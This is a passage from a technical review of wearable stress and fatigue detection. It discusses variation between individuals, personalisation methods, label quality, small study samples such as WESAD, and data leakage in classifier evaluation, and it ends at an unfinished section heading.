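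The effect of illness is harder to predict. *The association between electrodermal activity (EDA), depression and suicidal behaviour*, a systematic review, describes a small study in which depressed women reacted less than other women to every film clip. But the depressed patients in *Emotion anticipation and processing in depression* reacted less than healthy people to the coloured cues and more to the negative pictures, and fewer of them (46%) were low responders. A simple correction for depressed wearers would therefore sometimes be wrong. Vos and colleagues found that most stress studies recruit only healthy people, so classifiers have also had little data from which to learn such patterns.

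### The same wearer a week later

If people differed only in stable ways, a single fitting session would solve the problem. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which the previous section used to compare devices, can also measure how stable the differences are. *Resting Heart Rate Variability Measured by Consumer Wearables* defines it for repeated measurements as

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

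where V_between is the variance between people and V_within is the variance within one person from day to day. A value near 1 means that people keep their own levels, so a baseline from Monday still holds on Friday. Near 0, Monday's baseline says almost nothing about Friday.

Under laboratory conditions, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between repeated measurements of heart rate variability reaches about 0.8. Skin conductance tends to be less repeatable. *Responses of several measures to different intensity levels of upper limb exergames* tested 11 children with neurological diagnoses twice on video games that exercise the arms. The ICC for conductance on the hand was 0.67 at the easiest level and 0.29 at the hardest, although on the neck it stayed between 0.73 and 0.84. *Measures of Listening Effort Are Multidimensional* left skin conductance out of its main analysis because it was less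 consistent between sessions than pupil size or brain waves.

In *Ambulatory physiological measures obtained under naturalistic urban mobility conditions have acceptable reliability*, Korkmaz, Knauth and colleagues (2025) had 26 healthy young adults walk the same half-hour route through Cologne on two mornings about a week apart. Participants wore gelled electrodes on the palm and walked at a speed they had been trained to keep. The correlation between the two days was 0.60 for the size of responses, 0.53 for the tonic level and 0.28 for the number of responses. Squaring 0.28 shows that first-day counts accounted for only about 8% of the variation in second-day counts. Participants had fasted before one of the walks, but fasting made no significant difference to any single measure.

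Korkmaz and colleagues call their results acceptable, and for comparing groups of people they may be. But they give weak support to an alarm that sets a wearer's threshold for "many responses" once and never updates it. Sleep loss adds to the difficulty. In *Electrodermal Activity Is Sensitive to Sleep Deprivation*, nine people's recordings showed no spontaneous responses even though the electrodes were working, and all nine people were in the sleep-deprived group. A baseline recorded when a train driver is rested may therefore fit poorly after several night shifts.

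### New people and familiar people

A subject-independent test uses people whose data played no part in training, so it estimates how well a device will work for a new wearer. The usual form, which Schmidt and colleagues used, is leave-one-subject-out (LOSO), where each person in turn is left out of training and used for testing. A subject-dependent test uses new windows from people who also appear in the training data. It estimates how well the device might work once it has been trained on its wearer's data.

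Oliver and Dakshit (2025), in *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, ran both tests on WESAD with the same classifier, a small transformer, which is a neural network that learns how much each part of its input should affect its processing of the other parts. It took a one-second window of one raw chest-strap signal (700 readings), divided into 43 patches, and classified it as neutral, stress or amusement. They trained a separate network for each signal, counting each accelerometer axis as its own signal. For the subject-dependent test, they split each person's windows 80:20 in chronological order.

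| Chest signal | Accuracy on new people (LOSO) | Accuracy on familiar people |
|---|---|---|
| Heart (ECG) | 83.0% | 99.94% |
| Movement, third axis | 80.0% | 99.83% |
| Movement, first axis | 79.0% | 99.86% |
| EDA | 75.3% | 99.95% |
| Movement, second axis | 75.0% | 99.73% |
| Breathing | 69.0% | 99.95% |
| Muscle activity | 60.7% | 99.91% |
| Skin temperature | 55.0% | 99.93% |

The average rose from 72.1% to 99.9%. Even the scores on new people overstate performance, because a little over half the windows in this version of the task are neutral. Skin temperature scored 55%, about the same as answering "neutral" every time. For EDA, precision (positive predictive value) was 0.54 and sensitivity was 0.58.

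Oliver and Dakshit warn against reading the gap as the value of knowing someone's physiology. Each participant came for one session, so all of a person's stress windows come from one short stretch of one recording, with the strap at one tightness and the skin at one stage of warming up. Neighbouring seconds are almost identical, and the split can put one in the training data and the next in the test data. A network can then score well by recognising a stretch of the recording. This may be why skin temperature, which drifts slowly through a session, gained the most (44.9 points), though Oliver and Dakshit leave the cause open.

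Another of their results supports this. They tested the networks trained on familiar people on a different signal, without retraining. The network trained on skin temperature scored a macro-F1 of 0.93 on heart recordings (ECG). (F1 combines precision and sensitivity for one class into a single number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes.) One second of skin temperature is nearly a flat line, while one second of ECG contains a sharp heartbeat or two, so it's hard to see what pattern of stress a network could have learned from one and found in the other. The score may come from something else that the simultaneous recordings have in common, and Oliver and Dakshit don't claim to have found a shared physiological pattern.

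The two tests also scaled the signals differently, which could explain some of the gap. The scale came from the other participants for new people, and from the training part of their own recording for familiar people. To isolate physiology, researchers would have to record the same people on at least two days, train on the first and test on the second.

### Fitting the system to its wearer

| Remedy | What it needs from the wearer | Weakness in live use |
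|---|---|---|
| Normalising to the wearer | The average and spread of the wearer's signal | Studies often compute these from readings that come after the alarm |
| Calibration period | A recording made before use, usually at rest | It can be out of date by the next day |
| Personal threshold | Ordinary wear to limit false alarms, real events to measure sensitivity | Real events may be too few |
| Retraining | Labelled examples of each state | Somebody has to bring about or wait for the dangerous state |

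Normalising usually means replacing each reading x with z = (x − m)/s, where m is the mean and s the standard deviation of the wearer's readings. Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, measured how the source of m and s affects accuracy. They trained a small network on wrist EDA from WESAD and tested it by LOSO. Macro-F1 was 0.50 when m and s came from the training participants, and 0.68 when they came from the whole recording of the person under test. Nothing else changed, and in both cases the network had never seen that person's labels.

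A live device can't reproduce the second figure because it doesn't yet have the later readings needed to calculate the mean and standard deviation for the whole shift. Suppose a train driver's skin conductance reaches 6.2 µS at 2:05 p.m. If the rest of the shift is quiet, and the shift's mean is 6.0 µS with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reading has a z-score of 2, which looks like stress. If an emergency at 4 p.m. raises the mean to 6.5 and the standard deviation to 1.0, the same reading has a z-score of −0.3, which looks calm.

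Whole-recording normalisation may suit WESAD especially well because every participant went through the same mixture of phases, so readings that are high for a given person largely coincide with stress. When Chai and colleagues repeated the comparison on 26 people from a dataset of exercise and stress sessions, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.49. They also checked 50 published WESAD studies, and only five stated which data they had used for normalisation.

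A calibration period avoids the need for later readings, but it doesn't guarantee better results. On the second dataset, measuring each person against their own baseline gave 0.47, again below the 0.51 from using other people's statistics. Chai and colleagues also don't know how long the calibration recording would have to be. A baseline taken while sitting is also a poor guide to the wearer's normal range on a staircase.

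Normalisation can make classification worse for people with weak responses. Some researchers divide each response by the person's largest, as *Stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex* did separately for each day. If someone's largest response is barely above the noise, this division amplifies the noise until it looks like a strong signal.

Another option is to train on more varied data from other people, which requires nothing from the wearer. Chai and colleagues first trained their network to recognise artefacts in recordings from 43 other people, which raised its score on new WESAD participants from 0.50 to 0.58. That is nearly half the gain from whole-recording normalisation, and a live device could use this method. However, a simple logistic regression on hand-designed features reached 0.57 without the extra training, and on the second dataset the gain was too small to distinguish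 from chance.

Personal thresholds change only the score at which the classifier raises an alarm. The best threshold can differ a lot between people. In *Personalized modeling of stress and blood pressure reactivity using mobile health data*, Kargarandehkordi, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) followed 20 adults with high blood pressure for about four weeks and predicted their self-reported stress from heart rate, steps and blood pressure. The thresholds that best separated high stress from the rest ranged from 0.33 to 0.76. For one participant, the chosen threshold gave a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.00, so the system would have raised an alarm every time.

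The last option is to retrain the classifier on the wearer's own labelled data. *An Improved Subject-Independent Stress Detection Model Applied to Consumer-grade Wearable Devices* (2022) points out that calibrated models of this kind need annotated samples of both stress and its absence. Simon and Chetouani (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection*, compared several amounts of personal data on WESAD, using all the wrist sensors:

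| Data from the wearer | Accuracy | Share of wearers who gained |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (general model) | 84.0% | – |
| Unlabelled history | 87.9% | 71% |
| About 8 labelled windows | 88.1% | 71% |
| About 40 labelled windows | 96.2% | 97% |

Forty minutes' worth of labels is about as long as each person's whole recording. Each person contributed some 736 windows of 60 seconds, each starting three seconds after the last, so the recording lasted roughly 37 minutes. If the 40 labelled windows were spread evenly, they would cover nearly all of it, and almost every test window would share readings with a labelled one. The general model also used some information about the wearer, because the researchers had already standardised each person's signals.

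The version that uses unlabelled history is more interesting for a product. For each new window, it finds the 16 most similar windows in the wearer's history and uses them to adjust how the classifier interprets the new one. Simon and Chetouani also tested it using only windows recorded earlier, topped up with windows from other people, and accuracy fell only slightly, to 87.3%. With other people's windows alone, accuracy was 78.9%, worse than with no personalisation.

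### When the dangerous state is rare

The results were less reassuring at the start of each new phase, when the system had no earlier examples of that state from the wearer and relied on other people's data instead. Other people's data normally made up about 30% of the retrieved windows late in a session, but that share rose to around 70% at the first change of phase. A first seizure or a first collapse from heat would be the same kind of change.

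Studies that compare personalised and general models give mixed results, and the number of examples per person seems to explain much of the difference. In the study most favourable to personalised models, a four-week study by Kargarandehkordi and colleagues, they predicted high stress with an average AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.641 for one model trained on everyone. The shared model had also trained on data from each participant, so including a person's data in training can't by itself explain the gain. But three of the 16 people did better with the shared model, and another four had reported too little high stress to be included. The team also chose each person's best model on the same data it used for the final score, which inflates the result. For one person, high stress made up 0.52% of those data, probably a single report, and the personal model achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.000.

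*Development of personalized machine learning models for predicting panic attacks* used a smart ring to forecast the coming week's risk of panic attacks in 39 people. The personal models beat chance by 17%, while the general model did not beat it. Personalisation did not work for pain in *Uncertainty quantification in neural-network based pain intensity estimation*, which built a separate model for each of 87 people. Each model had to give a range that would contain the true pain level 95% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 4, the ranges were 3.12 points wide on average, so they ruled out very little. The general model's ranges were narrower, because no single person had supplied enough data to train a personal model well.

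Convulsions are much rarer than periods of stress, and it would be unethical to make a firefighter collapse to calibrate a device. Personal data therefore mostly show what is normal for the wearer. The manufacturer can use them to limit false alarms, for example by setting the alarm threshold at a score that the wearer exceeds only once a day in an ordinary week. The false alarm rate should then stay at about one a day as long as later weeks are similar. This does not measure sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the system detects.

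Measuring how sensitive an alarm is for one person takes many seizures. If a personalised alarm has detected all of n seizures, the lowest true sensitivity consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which pⁿ = 0.05. If it has detected three out of three, p is 0.37, so it might still miss most seizures. To show a sensitivity of at least 90%, it would have to detect 29 in a row, which would take almost two and a half years for someone who has one convulsion a month. The algorithm would also have to stay the same throughout, so this test doesn't suit a system that keeps retraining on its wearer.

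A classifier that learns what is normal for a worker can miss a danger that develops slowly. If its baseline follows the last hour of readings, the baseline will rise with the worker's heat strain, and the classifier may never detect a departure from it. A baseline fixed in the morning would catch the rise, but would also cause false alarms on any warm afternoon. The choice depends on whether the site can better tolerate missed heat strain or false alarms.

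A reasonable compromise is to learn the dangerous pattern from many people's events and use the wearer's data only to set the scale. This should work best for events that look similar in everyone, such as the jerking of a convulsion on an accelerometer, and worst for stress, because people react differently even to the same task. *Stress Classification and Personalization* (2021) reports that one WESAD participant looked forward to the stress phase and was cheerful throughout. Calibration can't help wearers whose skin produces no measurable response, so their alarms have to rely on another sensor.

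## What counts as the right answer when the state is stress or fatigue?

A classifier's score depends on the reference label, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they train or test a classifier. In the WESAD dataset, every window of one participant's stress phase is labelled "stress", although that person stayed cheerful throughout. A classifier that output "calm" may well have been right, but the test would count that output as an error.

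Experts can label convulsive seizures reliably by watching the patient on video and checking the EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They may disagree about a borderline case, but they rarely doubt that a convulsion took place. They may also misplace its start by a few seconds, which mislabels some training windows and slightly distorts the measured delay. Stress and fatigue are harder to observe, so researchers usually infer them from what they asked a person to do or from what the person reports feeling. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025) lists biological markers as another option, but a hormone level shows how the body reacted, which may differ from how the person felt.

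### Definitions of stress and fatigue

*Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life* quotes a common definition of stress as a process in which demands strain or exceed a person's capacity to adapt, with psychological and biological effects that may lead to disease. A device could therefore try to detect the demand, the bodily reaction or the feeling of stress. According to the same review, the reaction and the feeling often correlate only modestly.

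Vos and colleagues use a scheme that divides stress into four kinds: time pressure, worry about the future, situations beyond one's control, and worry about meeting particular people. They mark WESAD as involving all four, so a classifier trained on it may not recognise stress caused by a tight deadline alone.

*Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies of stress in college students. Ninety-seven used laboratory tasks, ranging from mental arithmetic to holding a hand in ice water. Eleven trained their models on surveys sent by text message, and the stress labels in one dataset were inferred from exam grades. Most studies sorted people into "stressed" and "not stressed", with no category for mild stress, and many didn't explain how they had identified psychological stress. The review also covers two studies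 of the stress score on Garmin watches. In one, the score was associated with positive moods but not with intense negative ones. In the other, it barely predicted the stress people reported.

Fatigue is no better defined. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) note in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* that it has no generally accepted definition. They treat mental fatigue as weariness and unwillingness to make an effort that build up during a task, and distinguish it from sleepiness, which comes from lost sleep and the body clock. Mental fatigue can be active, caused by hard mental work, or passive, caused by long, monotonous monitoring.

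### Labels from the phase of an experiment

Phase labels are easy to assign and have exact start and end times, but they record only what the experimenter did. Some people stay calm in the stress phase, and others are tense during the rest. One dataset in *On the Generalizability of ECG-based Stress Detection Models* (2022) comes from 25 people doing ordinary office work, sometimes with email interruptions or a shorter deadline. They reported feeling more rushed under the deadline. A later study labelled both the interruption and deadline sessions "stress", so about 75 minutes of each person's office work counts as stress because of when it was scheduled.

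Anything else that differs between phases can help a classifier tell them apart. If people rest sitting down and give a speech standing up, the classifier can learn to recognize posture. In WESAD, as *Time Series Classification via Topological Data Analysis* (2021) describes, the baseline always came first, when the wristband's dry electrodes would still have tended to read low. A classifier could therefore partly separate baseline from stress by how long the wristband had been on.

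Touati and Fekete (2026), in *Crouching Task, Hidden State*, tested how far a high score can depend on such clues. Both work for brain.space, which makes the EEG headset used in the study. They used 861 recordings of the Mannheim Multicomponent Stress Test, in which people rest, wait, practise and then do mental arithmetic at three levels of difficulty, while errors reduce a cash reward shown on the screen. A classifier given EEG, heart, EDA, face, posture and eye-movement data identified which of seven phases a new person was in with 85% accuracy.

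A classifier that received only eye movements did about as well as one that received data from all the sensors, reaching 90.3% against 90.8% on the 147 test recordings with eye tracking. The phases differ in what appears on the screen and how people have to respond, so their eye movements reveal which task they are doing.

Touati and Fekete compared the full classifier's output with people's performance. Over the whole session, higher outputs went with shorter reaction times (a correlation of −0.53), but the test also sped up from one block to the next. Within a single phase, the output didn't vary with reaction time, correctness or missed answers. EDA and heart measures separated rest from work but did not change steadily with difficulty. The phases came in the same order for everyone, so nobody can fully separate the effects of difficulty from those of tiredness or elapsed time in these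 recordings.

The classifier also worked to some extent on a different task, in which 177 people tracked moving discs on a screen. It distinguished tracking from rest very well (AUROC 0.960) and hard tracking from easy tracking less well (0.639). Among repetitions at the same difficulty, its output was unrelated to people's accuracy or their ratings of how hard the task had been. Its output was slightly higher when they reacted faster (a correlation of −0.07 with reaction time), although a heavier mental load should slow people down. These results are what one would expect if the classifier detected the task rather than stress. Performance and ratings are imperfect checks, since a stressed person can do well by trying harder, but the output of a good stress detector should have correlated more strongly with at least one of them.

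Researchers at Google had a similar problem when they developed a stress feature for a Fitbit watch. In *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings*, Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues (2025) put 45 employees through the Trier Social Stress Test by video call. They labelled the minutes in two ways, by the phase of the test and by hand wherever the signals showed a burst of arousal. Balanced accuracy was 0.79 with the phase labels and 0.73 with the hand labels. They kept the lower-scoring model because the other had mainly learned that readings sat at different levels in different phases. But the researchers placed the hand labels by looking at the same signals that the classifier receives, so the score can't confirm that anyone felt stressed.

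### Labels from self-report

Asking people is the most direct way to learn how they feel. Klimek, Mannheim and colleagues (2023), in *Wearables measuring electrodermal activity to assess perceived stress in care*, found self-reports in 88% of the 74 studies they reviewed. The studies used many different scales, and only 12% matched ratings to the electrodermal signal continuously. The others collected ratings before, during or after a task, or at intervals.

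Questioning people more often can change the state that researchers are trying to measure. In *Stress Detection Using Wearable Physiological and Sociometric Sensors* (2026), participants filled in an anxiety questionnaire before and after the Trier test. Their answers showed that they felt worse afterwards, but not how their stress varied from one part of the test to the next. The researchers did not ask during the test because that would have interrupted the procedure and reminded people that they were in an experiment.

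In daily life, a single self-report may have to serve as the label for hours of data. For *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025), two people reported three times a day whether they had felt stressed in the previous two hours. Two hours contain 240 half-minute windows, and a "yes" doesn't show which of them were stressful. If researchers label all 240 as stress, they train the classifier on many calm windows labeled as stress, and in testing they count its correct "not stressed" results as missed stress. The same work also uses a dataset in which nurses reported the start and end of stressful periods only after their shift, so the times depend on memory.

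Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues tried to allow for such errors in a study of 87 people who wore the Fitbit for a week. A phone app prompted them five to seven times a day to rate their stress and estimate how long it had lasted. If the algorithm detected stress within ten minutes of a reported episode, the researchers counted the whole episode as detected. Balanced accuracy was 69%, but randomly shuffling the detections within each day still gave 63%, so most of the apparent success came from the lenient matching.

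The study also reports an overall accuracy of 85%. Its sensitivity (47%), specificity (91%) and positive predictive value (47%) imply that about 14% of the minutes carried a stress label. A watch that never detected stress would therefore have been right about 86% of the time.

### Train drivers in a simulator and on a railway

Bosch and colleagues compared several measures of fatigue in the same people. They tested 14 professional train drivers in a simulator and six others on a railway line in Saxony closed to other traffic. Each driver drove for 15 minutes, did a memory task for an hour and drove for another 15 minutes. In the memory task, drivers heard three-digit numbers and typed either the current one or one from up to three steps earlier.

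The drivers wore a chest strap for heart activity, a breathing belt, an EDA sensor, an EEG cap and eye-tracking glasses. They rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 and sounded the horn whenever they saw an orange target beside the track. The simulator also counted missed responses on the dead man's handle, a control that drivers must keep operating to show they are awake.

| Average | Simulator, before and after the memory task | Railway, before and after the memory task |
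|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness rating | 3.21 → 5.50 | 2.17 → 3.33 |
| Heart rate variability (standardised) | −0.35 → 0.32 | −0.31 → 0.32 |
| Breathing rate (standardised) | 0.09 → −0.08 | 0.13 → −0.11 |
| EDA responses per drive | 40.6 → 41.4 | 46.2 → 58.6 |
| Reaction time (seconds) | 4.51 → 3.68 | 11.65 → 3.46 |
| Missed dead man's handle responses | 0.47 → 0.43 | – |

Drivers felt sleepier after the memory task. Their heart rate variability rose and their breathing slowed, both in the simulator and on the railway, as the researchers had expected. The researchers had also expected fewer EDA responses, but the number stayed level in the simulator and rose on the railway. EEG showed no clear effect of fatigue, and blink duration stayed about the same. Drivers reacted faster and missed about as many dead man's handle responses as before.

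None of these changes was statistically significant. With only six railway drivers, the smallest two-sided p-value the team's test can produce is 2/2⁶, or about 0.031. Correcting for just two comparisons lowers the significance threshold to 0.025, which no railway result could meet. The railway results are therefore weak evidence for or against any sensor.

Bosch and colleagues recommend heart rate variability and breathing rate as the most promising signals, and both are reasonable to test next. But the study had no comparison group that drove twice without the memory task, so sitting for two hours or getting used to the experiment might have caused the changes it measured.

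The faster reactions probably came from practice. The horn task on the railway was entirely new, and the average reaction time there fell by eight seconds, though only three drivers had usable times. Drivers who felt tired may also have tried harder.

A developer who trained a fatigue detector on these recordings would label the second drive as fatigued if they used the sleepiness ratings, but the first if they used reaction times. Both labels are questionable, because the ratings measure sleepiness, which Bosch and colleagues themselves distinguish from mental fatigue, and the reaction times seem to reflect practice. The memory task is also a doubtful stand-in for the job, because it causes active fatigue, while supervising an automated train is more likely to cause passive fatigue.

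Starting from the harm the alarm should prevent makes more sense. If the danger is that a train driver passes a red signal, researchers should test whether alarms come before late or missed responses to signals. The test would need a long, monotonous drive and drivers who have practised enough to stop improving. Even then, drivers can keep responding out of habit after their attention has lapsed, which is a known weakness of the dead man's handle.

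Another option is to test what the operator knows. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, had 31 people do a 24-minute flight simulation and paused it after each of its twelve parts to ask 18 yes-or-no questions about what was happening and what would happen next. Models using brain, heart, breathing, eye and EDA signals predicted the total score with a Q² of 0.36, where 1 means perfect prediction of new data and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The prediction is modest, but the reference is objective because each answer is right or wrong. This kind of reference suits simulators, since a train in service can't keep stopping for its driver to answer questions.

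### Student pilots in the air

Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions*, studied four student pilots aged 19 and 20 during real training flights. A wrist device recorded heart rate, EDA, skin temperature and movement. One pilot's EDA signal dropped to nearly zero partway through, so only three pilots had usable EDA data. Just before and after flying, the pilots marked their stress and fatigue on a line from none to extreme.

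All four participants felt more tired afterwards, while their stress ratings hardly changed. EDA rose in all three usable recordings, which Chowdhury and colleagues interpret as growing fatigue, whereas Bosch and colleagues had expected fatigue to reduce EDA responses. The two teams measured different parts of the signal, but without a common reference, researchers can read a rise in EDA as fatigue in one study and alertness in another.

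Heat may explain much of the rise in EDA. Wrist temperature rose by 2.0 to 4.8 °C. The pilot with the largest increases in both temperature and EDA, called Charlie in the study, flew at low altitude on an 85 °F (29 °C) day. EDA also peaked in two pilots after landing, when they had to push their aircraft back into place.

Charlie's heart rate reached 149 beats per minute, 57 above average, at about the time of a simulated engine failure during take-off. This could well be a stress response, but a rating given after landing can't confirm what a pilot felt at that moment. The researchers link later peaks to other simulated failures and to landings. They say the three failures happened within two to three minutes, but the peaks they list are about five minutes or more apart, so at least some of the matches must be wrong.

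The ratings support the finding that these four people felt more tired after flying than before. They can't show when the tiredness began, so they can't serve as a reference for an alarm meant to sound in flight.

### How wrong labels affect the score

Suppose a shift contains 1,000 windows, 20 of them truly stressful, and a perfect detector raises an alarm in exactly those 20. The reference is the wearer's diary, which marks 16 of the 20 as stressful. It also marks 49 calm windows as stressful because the wearer remembers the times only roughly.

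The diary marks 65 windows as stressful, and the perfect detector flags only 16 of them, so its measured sensitivity is 25% instead of 100%. It disagrees with the diary on 53 windows in total, so its measured accuracy is 94.7%. A classifier that reproduced all of the diary's mistakes would score 100% on both measures, although 49 of its 65 alarms would be false. A developer comparing the scores would choose that classifier over the perfect detector.

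Random label errors partly cancel out in training if there are enough examples, because nothing in the signal predicts them, but errors that follow a pattern don't. For example, if the stress phase always comes after the first 20 minutes, more recordings of the same experiment give the classifier more chances to learn when the phase occurs rather than how stress changes the signal.

### Group findings and individual alarms

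Imperfect labels can still be good enough for research on groups. Suppose that EDA is higher by D in the truly stressful windows of the example, and that the diary's errors are unrelated to EDA. Average EDA will then be higher by (16/65 − 4/935)D, or about 0.24D, in the windows marked as stressful in the diary than in the others. This difference is only about a quarter of the true one, but it has the same direction, and a large enough study can detect it.

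*Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation* (2026) lists several larger studies of long-term stress, including one that followed 361 health workers for five months. Another used EDA and movement data from 168 office workers to predict, with 69% accuracy, whether their score on a stress questionnaire had risen or fallen. An employer might average such results across workers to compare two shift patterns, since many of the individual errors would balance out.

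These errors don't balance out for an individual wearing an alarm. About 31% of the estimates in the office study were wrong about the direction of change, and a controller deciding whether to relieve a particular driver can't tell which ones. The controller also needs to know about the next few minutes, while the questionnaire covers weeks. If the only reference is the driver's own diary, even the manufacturer can't tell whether an alarm was missing because the detector failed or because the diary was wrong.

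## How much can a study of fifteen people show?

Half of recent studies on detecting stress in students use data from the same fifteen people. Sathyanarayana and colleagues reviewed 134 studies, of which 84 reused existing data, and 67 of those used the fifteen-person WESAD dataset. The other studies had between five and about a thousand participants, except for one questionnaire study with more than 18,000. Only four of the 134 justified their sample size.

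Vos and colleagues found much the same a few years earlier. The public stress datasets in their review had 10 to 35 people each, and almost all the studies that trained classifiers had fewer than 30. None of the studies reported a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs for a good chance of detecting an effect. Vos and colleagues calculated that a study needs at least 34 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between a signal and stress, and that WESAD's fifteen give only a 45% chance.

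Recordings have become longer, up to a week per person, but 19 of the 26 public datasets that Liu and Ning list still have fewer than 40 people. Longer recordings help only up to a point, because safety depends largely on how much people differ from one another.

### Fifteen people without a failure

A power analysis is about whether a signal tracks stress on average, but a safety manager also needs to know how many wearers the system will fail. Suppose a developer defines failure in advance as missing more than half of a person's real events, and the system fails none of fifteen test participants. If it fails a share p of all users, the chance of fifteen successes is (1 − p)¹⁵. That chance is 5% when p is 0.18, so at 95% confidence the system could still fail almost one user in five. This is the same calculation as the earlier one for one wearer's seizures, but it counts people instead of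 events.

| People tested, none failed | Share of users the system could still fail (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 15 (WESAD) | 18% |
| 35 (largest public dataset in the review by Vos and colleagues) | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 95 (all five datasets in Liu and Ning's benchmark together) | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure among the fifteen raises the bound from 18% to 28%. The bound also depends on who is excluded. The WESAD team dropped two of its 17 recruits because their sensors malfunctioned, which is reasonable when building a dataset. But a worker whose sensor malfunctions has no working alarm. If those two recruits count as failures, the bound is 33% even when the classifier works for the other fifteen.

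Some developers use even fewer people. *The implementation of a smart safety protection system* describes a deep-learning model trained on data from one WESAD participant. A model could perform flawlessly when tested on one person and still fail for 95% of users.

All these bounds assume that the participants are a random sample of future users. WESAD's participants were healthy young graduate students, so even the 18% applies only to people like them and can't be extended mathematically to, for example, a 55-year-old firefighter on blood-pressure medication.

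### Counting people instead of windows

Liu and Ning cut WESAD into 1,473 non-overlapping 30-second windows, about 98 per person. If these were independent observations, an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. But one person's windows share the same skin, strap and afternoon, so a classifier that misclassifies one of them is more likely to misclassify the next.

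Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of windows per person, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar one person's windows are in whether the classifier gets them right. Dividing the number of windows by D gives the effective number of observations, which is the number of independent windows that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.3, D is 1 + 97.2 × 0.3, or about 30, so the 1,473 windows give as much information as about 49 independent ones. The margin of error grows from 1.5 points to about 8.

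| Assumed ρ | Effective observations from 1,473 windows |
|---|---|
| 0 (windows from one person are no more alike than any others) | 1,473 |
| 0.01 | 747 |
| 0.1 | 137 |
| 0.3 | 49 |
| 1 (each person is always right or always wrong) | 15 |

The value of 0.3 is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement from WESAD, and the result depends heavily on it. ρ would be about 0.3 if a classifier had an accuracy of 94.5% for fourteen people and 27% for the fifteenth. If everyone's accuracy were within a few points of 90%, ρ would be closer to 0.01. Readers can estimate ρ for a given classifier only if the researchers publish their results for each person.

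Recording for longer can't make up for a lack of people. As m grows, the effective number approaches the number of people divided by ρ, which is 50 in this example. The WESAD team's 133,000 overlapping windows would count as about 50 observations, compared with about 49 for Liu and Ning's 1,473 windows. The same 1,473 windows spread across thirty people would count as about 95. The formula treats any two windows from the same person as equally alike, but neighbouring windows are usually more alike than distant ones.

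Sensitivity rests on even less evidence. The dataset has 326 stress windows, about 22 per person, but each person went through only one stress phase. An alarm meant to detect episodes of stress can therefore be tested on only fifteen episodes, all from the same kind of speech and arithmetic test.

### How test data leak into training

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the classifier, or influences the people building it, before the test. One cause is having the same people in the training and test data, but leakage can occur in other ways even if a study tests the classifier on one person at a time after training it only on the others.

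Overlapping windows are a common source of leakage. Neighbouring windows in the WESAD team's analysis share 99.6% of their readings, so if researchers shuffle such windows and set some aside for testing, nearly every test window has a near-copy in the training data. Henry, Lloyd and colleagues took 3,334 examples from WESAD's fifteen people for *On the robustness of machine learning models for stress and anxiety recognition* (2023), using 30-second windows that started six seconds apart. When they split the examples into ten parts and tested on each in turn, their best algorithm reached 81.1% accuracy on heart recordings. When they instead tested on people whose data was not used for training, its accuracy was 71.5%.

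That comparison removes the near-copies and all the test person's other data at once, so it can't show how much each contributes. It does show that the testing method mattered more than the choice of algorithm. In each test, six of the seven algorithms were within three points of each other, but all six lost 7.5 to 11.2 points when whole people were left out of training. The seventh, which Henry and colleagues had first trained on heart-attack data, did poorly in both tests.

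Overlap between windows can also make a classifier worse for new people. In a WESAD study cited by Liu and Ning, researchers tested each person with a classifier trained on the others. When they lengthened the step between windows from 0.25 to 30 seconds, every classifier's F1 score rose by more than 11 points, which they attributed to less redundancy between neighbouring windows.

Scaling leaks information when it uses the test data, as normalising over a whole recording does. Oliver and Dakshit avoided this. Using all the data to choose features is usually worse, because the choice then depends on the test labels as well as the signals.

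Suppose 116 features have nothing to do with stress, so each is equally likely to rise or fall when a person is under stress. A given feature will move in the same direction in at least 12 of 15 people about 3.5% of the time, so about four of the 116 will do so by luck. If a researcher picks those four using all fifteen people, and only then leaves people out to test them, the features will seem to work for at least 80% of the people. With 60 people, the chance that even one of the 116 features would look this consistent is under one in a thousand. These figures assume independent features. Real features overlap, but the risk is similar, and adding more windows from the same fifteen people hardly reduces it.

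Liu and Ning count four studies with leaks among the 22 EDA-only studies in their survey, though they describe five. In three, the researchers selected features on the same data they used to report performance. In the fourth, the researchers used the labels of all the measurements to compress the signals before dividing them into training and test sets, and reported 100% accuracy. In the fifth, the researchers scaled the features and searched for the best settings on all of WESAD before holding anyone out for testing, and reported 98.62%. Those are the two highest accuracies in the survey, and nobody can tell how much of either comes from the leak without repeating the analysis.

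Tuning can leak information about the test people in the same way. Most algorithms have settings, such as the number of trees in a random forest, and a researcher who tries many values on the test people will tend to choose those that happen to suit them. Even Henry and colleagues, who study robustness, seem to have tuned their settings once on the whole dataset and kept them when they left people out for testing. Their 71.5% may therefore be slightly too high. It is safer to set one person aside, use the other fourteen to choose the scaling, features and settings, test once on the person set aside, and repeat for each person.

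Reporting only the best of many models inflates results even when each model is tested properly. Suppose a team compares 20 models that are all 80% accurate, using data equivalent to 49 independent observations. If the models' errors were independent, the best model would score about 90% by luck. In practice the inflation is smaller, because models tested on the same people make many of the same mistakes. But the same selection happens across the field when dozens of teams test on WESAD and readers remember the highest score.

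### The 99.96% result

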